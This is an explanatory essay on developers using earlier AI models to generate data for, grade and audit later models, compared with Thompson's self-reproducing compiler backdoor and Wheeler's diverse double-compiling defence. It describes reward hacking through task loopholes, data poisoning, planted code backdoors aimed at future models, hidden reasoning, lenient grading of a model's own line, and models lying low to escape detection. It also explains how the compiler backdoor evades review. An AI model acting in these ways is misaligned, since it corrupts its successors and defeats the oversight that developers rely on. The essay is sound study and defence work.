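# Using earlier AI models to audit later ones, with lessons from compiler security

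## How earlier models help to make and check later ones

Companies that develop large AI models use their existing models to build the next ones. An existing model writes part of the new model's training data, grades the new model's answers during training, and writes much of the code that runs the process. At some companies, it also questions the new model before release and scores the transcripts for lying, sabotage and other bad behaviour.

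Using earlier models to help make and check later ones saves a great deal of human labour, but an earlier model with a hidden fault could pass it on and then fail to detect it. Programmers have worried about a similar problem since 1984, when Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns human-readable code into a runnable program) that could plant a secret entrance in every new copy of itself without leaving any trace in its source code. For AI, the question is whether developers can rely on an earlier model, presumed benign, to establish that later models are trustworthy.

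The earlier model is the predecessor and the later one the successor. The auditor is the model or person doing the examining, and the target is the model being examined.

### What goes into a model

A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection between the model's simple processing units. A training program sets the weights automatically. It repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors.

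A model is hard to check because nobody can infer its behaviour by inspecting the weights alone. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes "trained" artifacts, such as weights, from "symbolic" ones, such as scripts, whose behaviour a reader can work out from their contents. To check a model, an auditor has to run it and watch what it does, study its internal activity with tools that are still imperfect, or find out how it was made.

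In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model a huge and varied body of text, often with images and audio, to give it broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field. In fine-tuning, the developer then trains the resulting "base model" on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as examples of good answers to imitate.

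In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer can be a person, a mechanical check, such as whether code passes its tests, or another model.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the written reasoning of its R1 model to fine-tune several students, including DeepSeek-V3, and the fine-tuning of V3 reportedly cost about $10,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that other researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. So a student can change considerably even when little of its data comes from a teacher. These results concern skills, and it is a separate question whether a student also takes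 on traits that the data does not visibly contain, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment. The copy that a company releases is also a checkpoint. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, recommends that evaluators use checkpoints to track how a model's abilities and behaviour change during training.

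A model's lineage is everything it descends from: its starting weights, its training data, and the models that wrote or graded that data. Cesarano and Monperrus treat lineage as a graph in which each item points to the items derived from it. A model usually has many parents, some from other organisations, and current software records only part of the graph.

### The predecessor as maker

The most direct way for one model to shape another is to write its training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety and performance document published with the model in September, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the model's training data. Its account of that data does not name the other models. Models that generate data are not always released to the public. In August, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026)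 reported that Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased model internally for coding, agentic work and data generation, alongside the released Mythos 5.

*Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's April assessment of an earlier model called Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges that Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models early in its training. Those models had learned in a similar way from still earlier ones, going back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Mythos Preview could therefore have inherited a habit of leaving such content out, although Anthropic has not shown that it did. Such a habit would make the reasoning less useful to safety staff, who read it to find out what a model is doing.

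Earlier models also help make later ones, less visibly, by grading their answers during training. Reinforcement learning makes whatever the grader rewards more common, including anything it rewards by mistake. When Anthropic tested its monitoring of this stage, one trick the monitors failed to catch reliably was stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. A grader with a hidden preference, rather than an unintended weakness for confident answers, would have the same kind of influence on the later model.

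Developers other than Anthropic also use earlier models to train later ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system in which "judge services" score some of the reinforcement learning tasks. The system also includes a stage of on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates its own attempts and the teacher model gives a probability for every possible next fragment of text at each step. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This stage has no outside reward, so the teacher's probabilities are the only training signal.

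Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in June, according to a company blog post reported by Fortune (2026). By November, the company put the figure for new code above 90% in its share-offering documents, according to *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026). These figures cover the company's code in general, not only the programs that train models, and they do not measure how closely anyone reviewed it. According to the *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose ideas and test them. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI adds that each generation shapes the next more as AI systems do more of the work.

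Anthropic examined six routes to serious harm for Mythos Preview, and two of them directly involve later models. Mythos Preview could poison their training data, or it could leave backdoors in code to help a future misaligned model.

### The predecessor as auditor

The testing of Mythos 5.1 is also a good example of the auditor's role. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions, drawn from a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 scenarios. In each session, an investigator model tried to provoke bad behaviour from Mythos 5.1. It could play the user, invent tools and their results, connect Mythos 5.1 to a sandboxed computer, or rewind the conversation and try another approach. A separate judge, Mythos 5.1's immediate predecessor Mythos 5, then read the session and scored it on several dozen scales. Mythos 5 was also one of the two investigators, and the other was a variant of Mythos 5 without the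 usual safeguards.

Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts themselves, but the investigation produced tens of thousands, so models did most of the reading.

The same model can help train a later model and also audit it, giving scores in both roles. Training scores are used to change the later model's weights, but audit scores are not supposed to be. If a developer trained a model against its auditor, the model might learn to produce whatever the auditor scores highly, and a good audit result would then be weak evidence of alignment. For this reason Anthropic does not train directly against its alignment audits, which it likens to a test set kept out of the training data. Staff do read the audit results and sometimes change the training in response, so the auditor's judgement still has a little influence on the later model.

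### Previous releases and snapshots

"Earlier checkpoint" can mean two rather different things.

One possible auditor is a previously released model, such as Mythos 5 for Mythos 5.1. Its great advantage is that many people have used it for months on real work, so if it regularly sabotaged that work, somebody would probably have noticed. Its main drawback is that it is usually weaker than the model it has to examine.

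The other is a snapshot from the target's own training run. Developers save these routinely, and Anthropic tested snapshots of Mythos 5.1 throughout the later stages of its training. A late snapshot is nearly as capable as the finished model, but it has no history of public use and was trained on almost exactly the same data. If somebody poisoned that data early in the run, the late snapshot is poisoned too. A very early snapshot might be clean, but it may not yet be able to follow instructions or conduct an interview.

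Snapshots are therefore more natural as evidence than as auditors. A bad tendency might show itself halfway through training and then become hidden, so that only the intermediate copies reveal it. An earlier checkpoint can also serve as a baseline. The method in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) takes the difference in weights between a base checkpoint that the auditor trusts and a later, fine-tuned one, and compares it with the changes that known harmful and harmless fine-tuning produce. The auditor does not have to query the model or see the new training data. In one matched test, the method scored 0.991 at separating harmful from harmless changes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

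That is impressive, but it depends on whether the base checkpoint can be trusted. The method examines only what changed, so a fault already in the base checkpoint would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out.

### What an audit needs

An auditor's approval is informative only if the auditor is honest, is capable of finding the faults that matter, and does not fail in the same ways as the model it audits.

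An honest auditor reports what it finds. When a Claude model reviewed Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, it began by disclosing its conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." Its criticisms included that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic published them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is encouraging, but a clever and dishonest reviewer would write roughly the same thing about matters it did not mind disclosing.

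A more ordinary problem is that an earlier model may not be capable enough to find every fault. Before training Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer, Anthropic used older models to look for loopholes in the practice tasks that would let a model earn the reward without doing the work. The older models missed some, and training then rewarded Mythos 5.1 for exploiting them. A later review found that around half of these practice environments either encouraged cheating or left an accessible way to do it. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more loopholes when they get much more computing time and better instructions, though extra computing time doesn't help when an auditor finds a fault and doesn't report it.

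An example with invented numbers shows why an auditor needs to be independent of its target. Suppose one target in ten has a hidden fault, and the auditor passes 95% of sound targets but only 20% of faulty ones. After a pass, the chance of a fault drops from 10% to about 2.3% (0.1 × 0.2, divided by the sum of 0.1 × 0.2 and 0.9 × 0.95). Now suppose the auditor has the same blind spot as the target, and so passes 95% of faulty targets as well. After a pass, the chance of a fault is still 10%, so the audit has provided no information, even if the auditor was honest and thorough.

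Models from one developer could easily share blind spots, since they share data, methods and ancestors. They may also grade each other too leniently. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, the first Anthropic model to do so since Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos 5.1 was not the judge in its own audit, so the finding matters mostly for anything it judges later.

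### Why "presumed benign" is an assumption

In this context, a benign model is one with no hidden aim or backdoor that would corrupt its work on other models, though it may have other flaws. No test can currently establish that a model is benign, so a developer who relies on an earlier model has to assume that it is. Security engineers call something in this position a trust anchor. They assume it is sound and derive their trust in everything else from it.

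Anthropic set out the usual case for this assumption in April. It believes its earlier models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, were not skilled enough to hide a coherent bad goal across an enormous volume of use. If they had been pursuing one, warning signs would have appeared, and none did. The company's methods therefore seem to produce models without such goals, and a new model made in much the same way is probably similar. Anthropic calls this a continuity argument. It also cites some limited study of the models' internals, and experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to produce misaligned models. They found that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment.

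Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in this argument. The jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases, so Anthropic put less weight on continuity than before. It also could not rule out deliberate poisoning of the training data, which can alter a model even when the rest of the process is similar. And a model might in principle avoid doing anything noticeable for many months so as not to get caught. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models because they were poor at concealment.

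The case for trusting an old model rests largely on its having been too weak to deceive anyone. There is therefore more reason to presume older and weaker models benign, but they are also less likely to catch a much stronger successor.

The presumption can also lose support over time. In September Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Outside evaluators had caught those incidents, which the company's own alignment evaluations had missed.

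### Four views

There are four broad views on what to do about all this, and a developer could act on more than one of them.

- Trust the earlier model: a predecessor with a long and clean record is a good auditor, and its approval should count as real evidence.
- Suspect the whole line: a fault in one model can reach its successors through data, grades or code, so approval from inside the lineage is worth little.
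- Bring in auditors of other descent: models from other developers, or people, are less likely to make the same mistakes as the target.
- Rely on records and repeated training: keep a tamper-evident account of the data, code, machines and models behind each new model, and rerun parts of the training to check that the account is true.

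## Thompson's compiler attack

Thompson's attack depends on the common practice of using compilers to build new compilers, which dates from about 1960. Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, first tried the attack in the 1970s, before his 1984 lecture.

### Why compilers compile themselves

A compiler translates source code, which programmers can read and check, into an executable, a file of machine instructions for the processor. Executables are very hard to read, so anyone who wants to know what a program does normally reads the source and assumes that the executable matches it.

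A compiler is a program, so it must itself be compiled. Programmers write the first compiler for a new language in some other language, but they usually write later versions in the new one. The standard Unix compiler for C, for example, was written in C. To add a feature to C, programmers edited the compiler's source and compiled it with the old compiler, which gave them a new compiler that supported the feature. A compiler built with itself also benefits from its own latest speed improvements, as Wheeler (2009) points out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

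The result is that nearly every compiler executable has another executable as its parent.

### The lecture's three stages

Thompson described the attack on receiving the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, starts with an old student puzzle: write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. This looks impossible, because a program that contained its own text in quotation marks would also have to contain the quotation marks, and so on for ever. The solution is to use one piece of text twice, first as instructions and then as data. Lecture notes from NYU (2025) give a version in English:

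> Print this followed by its quotation: "Print this followed by its quotation".

A self-reproducing program prints its own source code when it runs. Thompson's attack needed two properties of such programs. Another program can easily write one, and it can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest.

The second stage concerns information that remains in a compiler although it is no longer in the compiler's source. C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line, and the compiler has to replace those two symbols with the character's number. In effect, the C compiler's source defined `\n` as `\n`. This circular definition worked because the older compiler that translated it already contained the number.

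Now suppose a programmer wants to add `\v` for a vertical tab. A circular line fails this time, because the existing compiler has no number for `\v`. So the programmer writes the number 11 instead, compiles the source and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with `\v`, and the source still compiles correctly. The fact that `\v` means 11 is now only in the executable, and each compiler builds it into the next one.

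There is nothing sinister about this, but an attacker can use the same procedure to teach a compiler something worse. In the third stage Thompson adds two changes to the compiler's source:

- When the compiler is given the login program, it inserts a backdoor, so that login accepts a password known to the attacker as well as the real one.
- When the compiler is given its own source, it inserts both of these changes.

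The second change is a self-reproducing program that also copies the first. The attacker compiles the altered source once, installs the executable and deletes both changes from the source.

### Three generations

The original code survives. Russ Cox, who led work on the Go programming language, got it from Thompson and ran it in a simulator of 1970s Unix. He describes this in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a post on his blog research!rsc. The file sizes he reports make it easy to follow how the backdoor passes from one compiler to the next.

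| Compiler | Its source | Built with | Its executable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Clean | A clean compiler | 10,724 bytes, clean |
| Generation 1 | Both changes added | A clean compiler | 12,918 bytes, backdoored |
| Generation 2 | Clean | Generation 1 | 12,918 bytes, backdoored |
| Generation 3 | Clean | Generation 2 | 12,918 bytes, backdoored |

The original and generations 2 and 3 have the same source. The extra 2,194 bytes came from the compiler used for the build. Cox then installed the backdoored compiler, rebuilt it again from clean source, and used it to compile a clean copy of the login program. He could now log in as the administrator with the password "codenih".

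Thompson's backdoor takes 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. It works crudely, by comparing each line of text the compiler reads with a few fixed phrases. When compiling the login program, it looks for the line that encrypts the typed password and adds code after it. When compiling the compiler itself, it looks for three particular lines, adds a function call to two of them, and appends its own complete text at the end. The source file on disk stays unchanged, but the later steps of compilation work on the altered copy. Programmers could ask the compiler to print this intermediate text, so Thompson made the backdoor do nothing when they did.

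Reading the source finds nothing because there is nothing in it to find. An auditor could check every line of the compiler and the login program, correctly conclude that both were sound, and still be running a system that lets the attacker in. Recompiling everything doesn't help either, if the only compiler to hand is the bad one. Many developers also build a compiler with itself, build it again with the result, and check that the two executables agree. Cox's generations 2 and 3 agree in every byte, so a backdoored compiler passes. (Generation 1 differs from them in six bytes, only because the executable includes the name of its source file.)

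Anyone who reads the machine instructions can, in principle, see the backdoor. Wheeler considers this impractical for industrial-size compilers, since reviewers would have to repeat the work for each new version. He also reports that Thompson tampered with the disassembler, which turns machine instructions into readable text, although the code Cox published does not include that part.

Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs for his attack. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) demonstrates this with an attack that uses `strip` instead of the compiler. Developers run this small utility on finished executables to remove unneeded information. The backdoor survived a rebuild of a real Linux distribution. Because `strip`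 handles finished executables, the attack can infect programs written in several languages.

### From Multics to Delphi

The idea was about ten years old when Thompson gave his lecture. Two US Air Force officers, Karger and Schell (1974), described it in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* after trying to break into Multics, an operating system with an unusually strong emphasis on security. They explained that an intruder who alters an executable leaves no trace in the source code but loses the backdoor when someone recompiles the program. A "trap door" in the compiler could put the backdoor back each time, and because the Multics compiler was written in the language it compiled, the trap door could also reinsert itself when the compiler was recompiled. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their other attacks, and thought a foreign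 agent would consider even several hundred times as much to be nominal.

Karger and Schell planted an ordinary trap door in Multics, made harmless, to see whether anybody would notice, but they did not build the compiler version. According to their 2002 paper, *Thirty Years Later*, the manufacturer shipped the trap door to the Pentagon, and nobody found it until about a year after their earlier report came out, even though that report contained a hint. Thompson remembered reading the report but could not identify it, so his lecture credits an "Unknown Air Force Document". Karger and Schell later sent him a copy.

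Thompson's files date from June 1975. He tried the attack on PWB, another group at Bell Labs. McIlroy (2021) recalls in *Thompson trojan put into practice* that someone in PWB noticed an experimental compiler on the research group's machine and took a copy.

The participants disagree about how the attack ended. Ritchie (1982) wrote in *Joy of reproduction* that the backdoor lasted several months, until someone happened to copy in a clean program from another system. Thompson (2021) said in an email to a Unix history list that a bug of his made the compiler grow by a byte each time PWB recompiled it, and that the group played with it until the self-reproducing part broke. He wasn't sure they ever understood what they had. Mashey (1982), who used one of the affected systems, recalled in *Joy of Reproduction* that the giveaway was a function name that appeared in the compiler's list of symbols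 but not in its source. His account deserves more weight than Wheeler's dissertation, which says that nobody detected the attack, because Mashey was there and wrote within about seven years of the events. Ritchie and Thompson both say that the backdoored compiler never left Bell Labs.

The best-known case outside a laboratory is a virus called Induc, which spread through Delphi, a programming environment popular in Russia and Brazil. When an infected program ran on a computer with a suitable version of Delphi, it added the virus to the source of a standard library file, compiled that file, and deleted the altered source. Every program the developer then built with Delphi carried the virus to other machines. Securelist's *Induc, the innovative file infector* shows a fragment of the code, which holds its own text in quoted strings, much like the student puzzle.

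A Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, identified Induc in August 2009. By then it had been circulating for about a year, according to Securelist's *A short history of Induc*, and had infected a popular media player and a messaging program. It had also infected some software for stealing bank details. Induc did nothing except spread, which gave antivirus programs little to detect. The messaging program checked itself for tampering each time it started, but it was already infected when its developers computed the reference value, so removing the virus made the check fail.

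Induc resembles Thompson's attack but is not a full example of it. It altered a library file, not the compiler's own executable, and spread between machines inside compiled programs. It did not have to survive the recompilation of Delphi itself.

### What the attack needs to survive

Let *s* be the compiler's current, clean source and *C*ₙ the executable of generation *n*. Compiling *s* with *C*ₙ produces the next generation, so *C*ₙ₊₁ = *C*ₙ(*s*). The attack survives this step if *C*ₙ₊₁ contains both of Thompson's changes although *s* contains neither. It has to survive every step, because a clean compiler working on clean source produces another clean compiler, and the attack then ends unless the attacker reinserts it.

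The compiler must therefore recognise its own source every time, even after programmers have edited it. Thompson's code depends on finding its three lines in order. If a programmer had reworded the first, the next compiler would not have contained the attack. If only the third had changed, the new compiler would have contained a call to a function that did not exist, and the build would probably have failed with an error naming that function. Matching too loosely is also dangerous, because a compiler that mistakes another program for itself will damage that program and attract attention.

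Wheeler calls this susceptibility to failure "fragility" and warns defenders not to rely on it. An attacker can include many narrow triggers, so that some still work when others fail. Programmers who notice odd behaviour may take it for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it.

Recognition is useless unless the compiler also re-inserts the change correctly, including the code that does the re-inserting. Small errors can build up over generations. Thompson's extra byte did no harm in any single generation, but it made the compiler grow, which could raise suspicion when nobody had changed the source. Still, his attack was deterministic, so the same compiler and the same source always gave the same result. This does not carry over neatly to AI. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), which tries a similar attack on coding agents that rewrite themselves, finds that success depends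 partly on things the attacker does not control.

Finally, the attack lasts only if nobody replaces the compiler with one from outside the line. It helped Thompson that C was changing so fast at PWB that an old compiler often could not compile the newest source. As Mashey recalled, users therefore had to take the new source and the new executable together. In Ritchie's account, copying a single program from another machine was enough to end the attack, even if the person who copied it suspected nothing. Discovery usually ends it too, since people who find a bad compiler look for another one. An attacker can write better triggers and more careful copying code, but cannot prevent somebody from compiling the same source with an unrelated compiler, which is the starting point of Wheeler's test, diverse double-compiling.

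## How compiler researchers answered the attack

Two honest compilers almost always produce different files from the same source, because they choose different machine instructions and arrange them differently. So if researchers compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, a difference between the result and the suspect executable isn't evidence of an attack. Showing that two different files behave identically is very hard in practice, and no procedure can do it in every case.

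In a short online post in 1998, the programmer Henry Spencer suggested getting round this by using the result of the first compilation to compile the source again, and only then comparing. He never pursued the idea. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling and gave the first public demonstration in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). His 2009 dissertation added formal proofs and a trial on an industrial compiler.

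### The test step by step

Let *C* be the executable of the suspect compiler, and *s* the source it supposedly came from. Let *T* be a second compiler, which the tester has reason to trust for this job. *T*(*s*) is the executable that *T* produces from *s*. The test has three steps:

1. Compile *s* with *T*. This gives a new compiler, *X*₁ = *T*(*s*).
2. Compile *s* again, this time with *X*₁. This gives *X*₂ = *X*₁(*s*).
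3. Compare *X*₂ with *C*, bit by bit.

If the two files are identical and certain assumptions hold, *C* does what its source specifies and has nothing hidden in it. If the files differ, at least one of the assumptions behind the test is false. A backdoor is one possible reason, but there are many mundane ones.

These steps assume that the suppliers built the compiler with a copy of itself. Often they used a slightly different parent compiler instead, such as the previous release. The tester then also needs the parent's source, *p*, and compiles it first, so that *X*₁ = *T*(*p*) and *X*₂ = *X*₁(*s*).

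Wheeler advises testers to first repeat the supplier's own build and check that it reproduces *C*. A backdoored compiler can pass this check, so passing proves little about security. But if the check fails, the tester is missing some detail of how the supplier built *C*, and the main comparison would probably fail for the same reason.

### Why honest compilers agree the second time

Wheeler's example is a short program that adds 2 and 2 and prints the result. Two C compilers will turn it into different executables, but both executables print 4.

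When *s* is the source of a compiler, *T* and an honest *C* compile it into two different executables, *X*₁ = *T*(*s*) and *C*(*s*). Both are versions of the same program, so they should give the same output for the same input. An honest compiler built with itself reproduces itself, so *C*(*s*) = *C*. The second step compiles *s* with *X*₁, so *X*₂ = *X*₁(*s*) = *C*(*s*) = *C*, even though *X*₁ and *C* may share almost no bytes. *T* can also produce code for a different type of processor, provided that *X*₁ then generates code for the original type.

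If *C* is backdoored, the two sides no longer match. Neither *T* nor *s* contains the backdoor, so *X*₁ and *X*₂ are clean. If someone ran the test on the Thompson compiler that Cox revived, *X*₂ should be the clean 10,724-byte file, and the suspect would be the backdoored 12,918-byte file.

All this depends on the compiler being deterministic. Most compilers are, or have a setting that makes them so, because programmers find unpredictable compilers very hard to debug. The usual exceptions are compilers that write the date into their output or use random numbers to choose between optimisations. *T* doesn't have to be deterministic, because even if two runs of *T* give different versions of *X*₁, both versions will produce the same *X*₂.

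### What Wheeler proved

Wheeler used an automatic theorem prover to find three proofs, and a separate program to check them.

The main proof shows that if *C* is identical to *X*₂, then *C* does exactly what *s* specifies. It assumes that *T* translates *p* correctly, and that *p* describes a compiler able to translate *s* correctly. *X*₁ is then a correct translation of *p*, so it correctly translates *s* into *X*₂, which therefore does exactly what *s* specifies. The tester also has to trust the machines that run the test, the program that compares the files, and the way the files were obtained.

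Another proof shows that honest compilers pass the test, which would be of little use if they usually failed. This proof also assumes that the suppliers built *C* from *s*, that their parent compiler corresponded to *p*, and that *p* describes a deterministic compiler that doesn't rely on the quirks of one machine. If all the assumptions hold, *X*₂ and *C* are equal. A mismatch therefore means that at least one assumption is false, but the tester can't tell which from the mismatch alone.

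The remaining proof is a convenience. It shows that the parent corresponds to *p* if the suppliers built the parent with an even older compiler that translated *p* correctly. In that case, the tester doesn't need to assume this correspondence separately.

*T* only has to translate one program, *p*, correctly. It can be slow and lack most features of a modern compiler. It can also be full of bugs, and even contain backdoors of its own, as long as none of them affects the compilation of *p*.

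Even a trustworthy *T* may be too slow or limited for daily work. More importantly, if people used *T* for everything, they would depend on it alone, and an attacker would only have to subvert *T*. When *T* is used to check *C*, the attacker has to subvert both, and in the same way.

A match does not show that the source is harmless. If *s* openly contains malicious code, *C* and *X*₂ will both contain it and the test will pass. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding calls that reported usage data to the programs it compiled. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives this as an example of something his test would not typically detect. Somebody still has to read the source, but that is normal work for programmers, unlike reading millions of bytes of machine code.

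### Trials on real compilers

In his first trial, Wheeler used the Tiny C Compiler (tcc) as the suspect and GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, as *T*. He had built the tcc executable himself and had good reason to think it was clean, so the files should have matched, but they did not.

After much effort, Wheeler traced the differences to two bugs in tcc. One affected how it converted certain 8-bit numbers into 32-bit ones. The source of tcc used this conversion to decide whether a constant would fit into a single byte. A copy of tcc compiled with GCC made the decision correctly, but a copy compiled with tcc sometimes chose a longer instruction with the same effect. The other bug was that tcc stored a 10-byte number in a 12-byte space and never set the two spare bytes, so they held whatever was already in memory. Neither bug was related to security. Wheeler changed the source slightly to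 avoid them, and the files then matched exactly.

Wheeler tried the test on an actual attack, using two small Lisp compilers written by Goerigk. One was honest, and the other contained a trusting-trust attack aimed at a login program. Both compiled an ordinary factorial program into identical code, and each could reproduce itself from the honest compiler's source. With a standard Lisp system as *T*, *X*₂ was identical to the honest compiler but different from the malicious one. A listing of the differences immediately showed code that looked for the login program.

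GCC was hard to check because of its size. Wheeler first tried to check the copy that came with Fedora, a widely used version of Linux. He gave up after many attempts because the Fedora project had not recorded everything needed to rebuild an identical file. He then built a fresh copy of GCC 3.0.4 as the suspect and used Intel's C compiler as *T*. He chose this old version because Intel's compiler could not easily compile the newer ones he tried.

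The files still differed. GCC's executable included the name of the folder in which it was built, so Wheeler had to use the same folder name each time. The build also relied on an obsolete form of a standard Unix command. The problem that took longest to find was in how GCC rebuilt itself, which it did in several stages. Contrary to its documentation, it copied one of its libraries from an early stage without recompiling it, so the finished executable mixed output from two different compilers. Once Wheeler forced the library to be rebuilt, every file matched, including a main compiler file of 6,247,750 bytes.

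These trials are good evidence that the test works on compilers of realistic size and detects very small differences. They are weaker evidence about the compilers people use, since Wheeler prepared the suspects himself or knew in advance which one was malicious. They also show how much work a mismatch can cause even when there is no attack, as happened when both C compilers failed at first.

Wheeler knows of one public use of the test on a compiler that other people depend on. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler used to build Linux systems from scratch, compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc. Each time they got the same file, bit for bit. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because three of the checks used versions of the same compiler and the distributions share many components. He also describes a 2018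 thesis by Yrjan Skrimstad, who built a trusting-trust attack for the Go language and detected it with three compilers instead of two.

### Using an older compiler as the check

Several precautions can make it unlikely that *T* has a backdoor that matters. The tester can choose a *T* that shares no code with the suspect, run it on a different processor and operating system, or reword the source so that it no longer triggers a backdoor. Wheeler also recommends "diversity in time", which means using a compiler much older than the suspect.

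To spoil the test, *T* would have to recognise the suspect's source and insert exactly the right changes. Someone who tampered with *T* before the suspect existed would not have known what source to target. An attacker might get round this by writing the suspect's source to trigger a backdoor already in *T*, but that would require control over the source and detailed knowledge of the backdoor.

The old compiler only has to translate one program correctly. It does not have to evaluate the new compiler or find flaws in it, so its task is far easier than that of an old AI model auditing a successor.

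Using a newer compiler to check an older one gives less confidence than the reverse, because an attacker can easily put backdoors for many existing compilers into a recent release. The check still has some value because the attacker would have to subvert both compilers.

The old copy must also be unaltered, because an attacker who can change the archive can plant a backdoor in a compiler from twenty years ago. Wheeler suggests using protected original disks or comparing copies that different people have kept independently.

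Wheeler considers it a weaker test to use an earlier release of the suspect compiler as *T*, although such a release can probably compile the source. Suppose an attacker plants a self-reproducing backdoor in version 5 of a compiler, and a tester wants to check version 8. If the tester uses version 4 as *T*, then *X*₂ is clean and the test exposes the backdoor. Version 6, however, already has the backdoor. If that backdoor is triggered by the source of version 8, version 6 will insert it into *X*₁, which will pass it on to *X*₂, and the files will match. An earlier release is therefore a sound check only if it predates the attack, and the tester usually doesn't know when the attack happened. An earlier release gives more confidence if the compiler has since changed so much that it is in effect a different program.

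Checking one release also doesn't show that later ones are safe. In what Wheeler calls a "pop-up" attack, somebody adds malicious code to the source of version 2 and removes it from version 3. A reviewer who tests version 1 and reads the source of version 3 will find nothing wrong, but version 3 may have inherited a backdoor from the compiler that built it. It is safest to test each release before using it to compile anything. Where that is impractical, Wheeler recommends testing at unpredictable times.

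An old compiler may also lack language features that the new source code uses. The tester can first translate those parts into simpler code, or write a basic compiler for the purpose, but then has to trust the translation or the basic compiler too.

### Could an attacker prepare for the test?

An attacker who expects the test can try to put the same backdoor into *T*. This is hard because the defender chooses *T*, and can choose it after the attack. The attacker would have to subvert every compiler the defender might plausibly use, keep all those backdoors working, and make sure each had exactly the same effect on the suspect's source, since any difference would show up in the comparison. A defender can also repeat the test with several compilers, or write one and keep it secret.

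An attacker could also interfere with the test itself. A compromised computer could supply a clean copy of the compiler whenever someone copied the file, and run a different one the rest of the time. To prevent this, the tester can switch the machine off and read its disk from another computer.

Some doubt will normally remain, because hardly anyone will have proved that *T* and the machines used in the test are clean. Wheeler compares a pass under these conditions to proof in a court of law rather than in mathematics. More tests with more varied compilers strengthen the evidence but never remove all doubt.

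A different objection is that two separately written compilers may contain the same honest mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different people write programs to the same specification and ran them on a million test inputs. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely to fail on it too than chance would predict.

Wheeler accepts that the test can miss ordinary bugs. If *T* and the suspect's parent mistranslate the source in the same way, the files will match and nobody will notice. But a self-reproducing backdoor is a substantial piece of deliberate programming, and two teams will not write the same one by accident. The compilers also have to agree on only one or two particular sources, not a million varied inputs. This seems a good answer for Thompson's attack, but it depends on the fault being deliberate and elaborate, and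 would not apply to a simple mistake that two programmers could easily both make.

### Reproducible builds

Comparing files bit by bit is pointless if the same build gives slightly different files each time. A reproducible build gives identical output from the same inputs, which is useful for much more than compilers. If a supplier publishes a program with a reproducible build, along with its source, anyone can rebuild the program and check that the result is identical to the published file.

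Independent rebuilding catches tampering on the supplier's own machines. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, disclosed in 2020, the intruders installed a program that waited for the compiler to start and then altered a source file during the build. The company's stored source stayed clean, but its customers received a backdoor. Wheeler recommends independent rebuilding as a defence because rebuilding from the clean source elsewhere would have produced a different file from the one customers received.

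Making a build reproducible is mostly tedious work. Programs often contain the date of the build, the name of a folder, or a list of files in whatever order the computer supplied them. A more obscure difference arises because the Lisp standard allows one system to print an expression as `(QUOTE FOO)` and another to print it as `'FOO`. Developers of one Lisp compiler had to work around this, and sort various lists, before different Lisp systems would build the same file.

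Reproducible builds have spread widely since Wheeler's struggle with Fedora. Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, aims to make every package reproducible, and Wheeler reports a lot of progress. Yocto, a project for building Linux systems for small devices, automatically checks that each of its builds is reproducible. The messaging company Telegram supports reproducible builds of its phone apps. Apple encrypts the apps in its store, though, so checking the iPhone version requires a phone with Apple's restrictions removed.

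Where exact reproduction is too much work, Wheeler suggests what he calls a semantically equivalent build. The rebuilt package may differ from the published one in ways that should not affect how it runs, such as dates or a few extra files. This is easier, but someone has to decide which differences are harmless.

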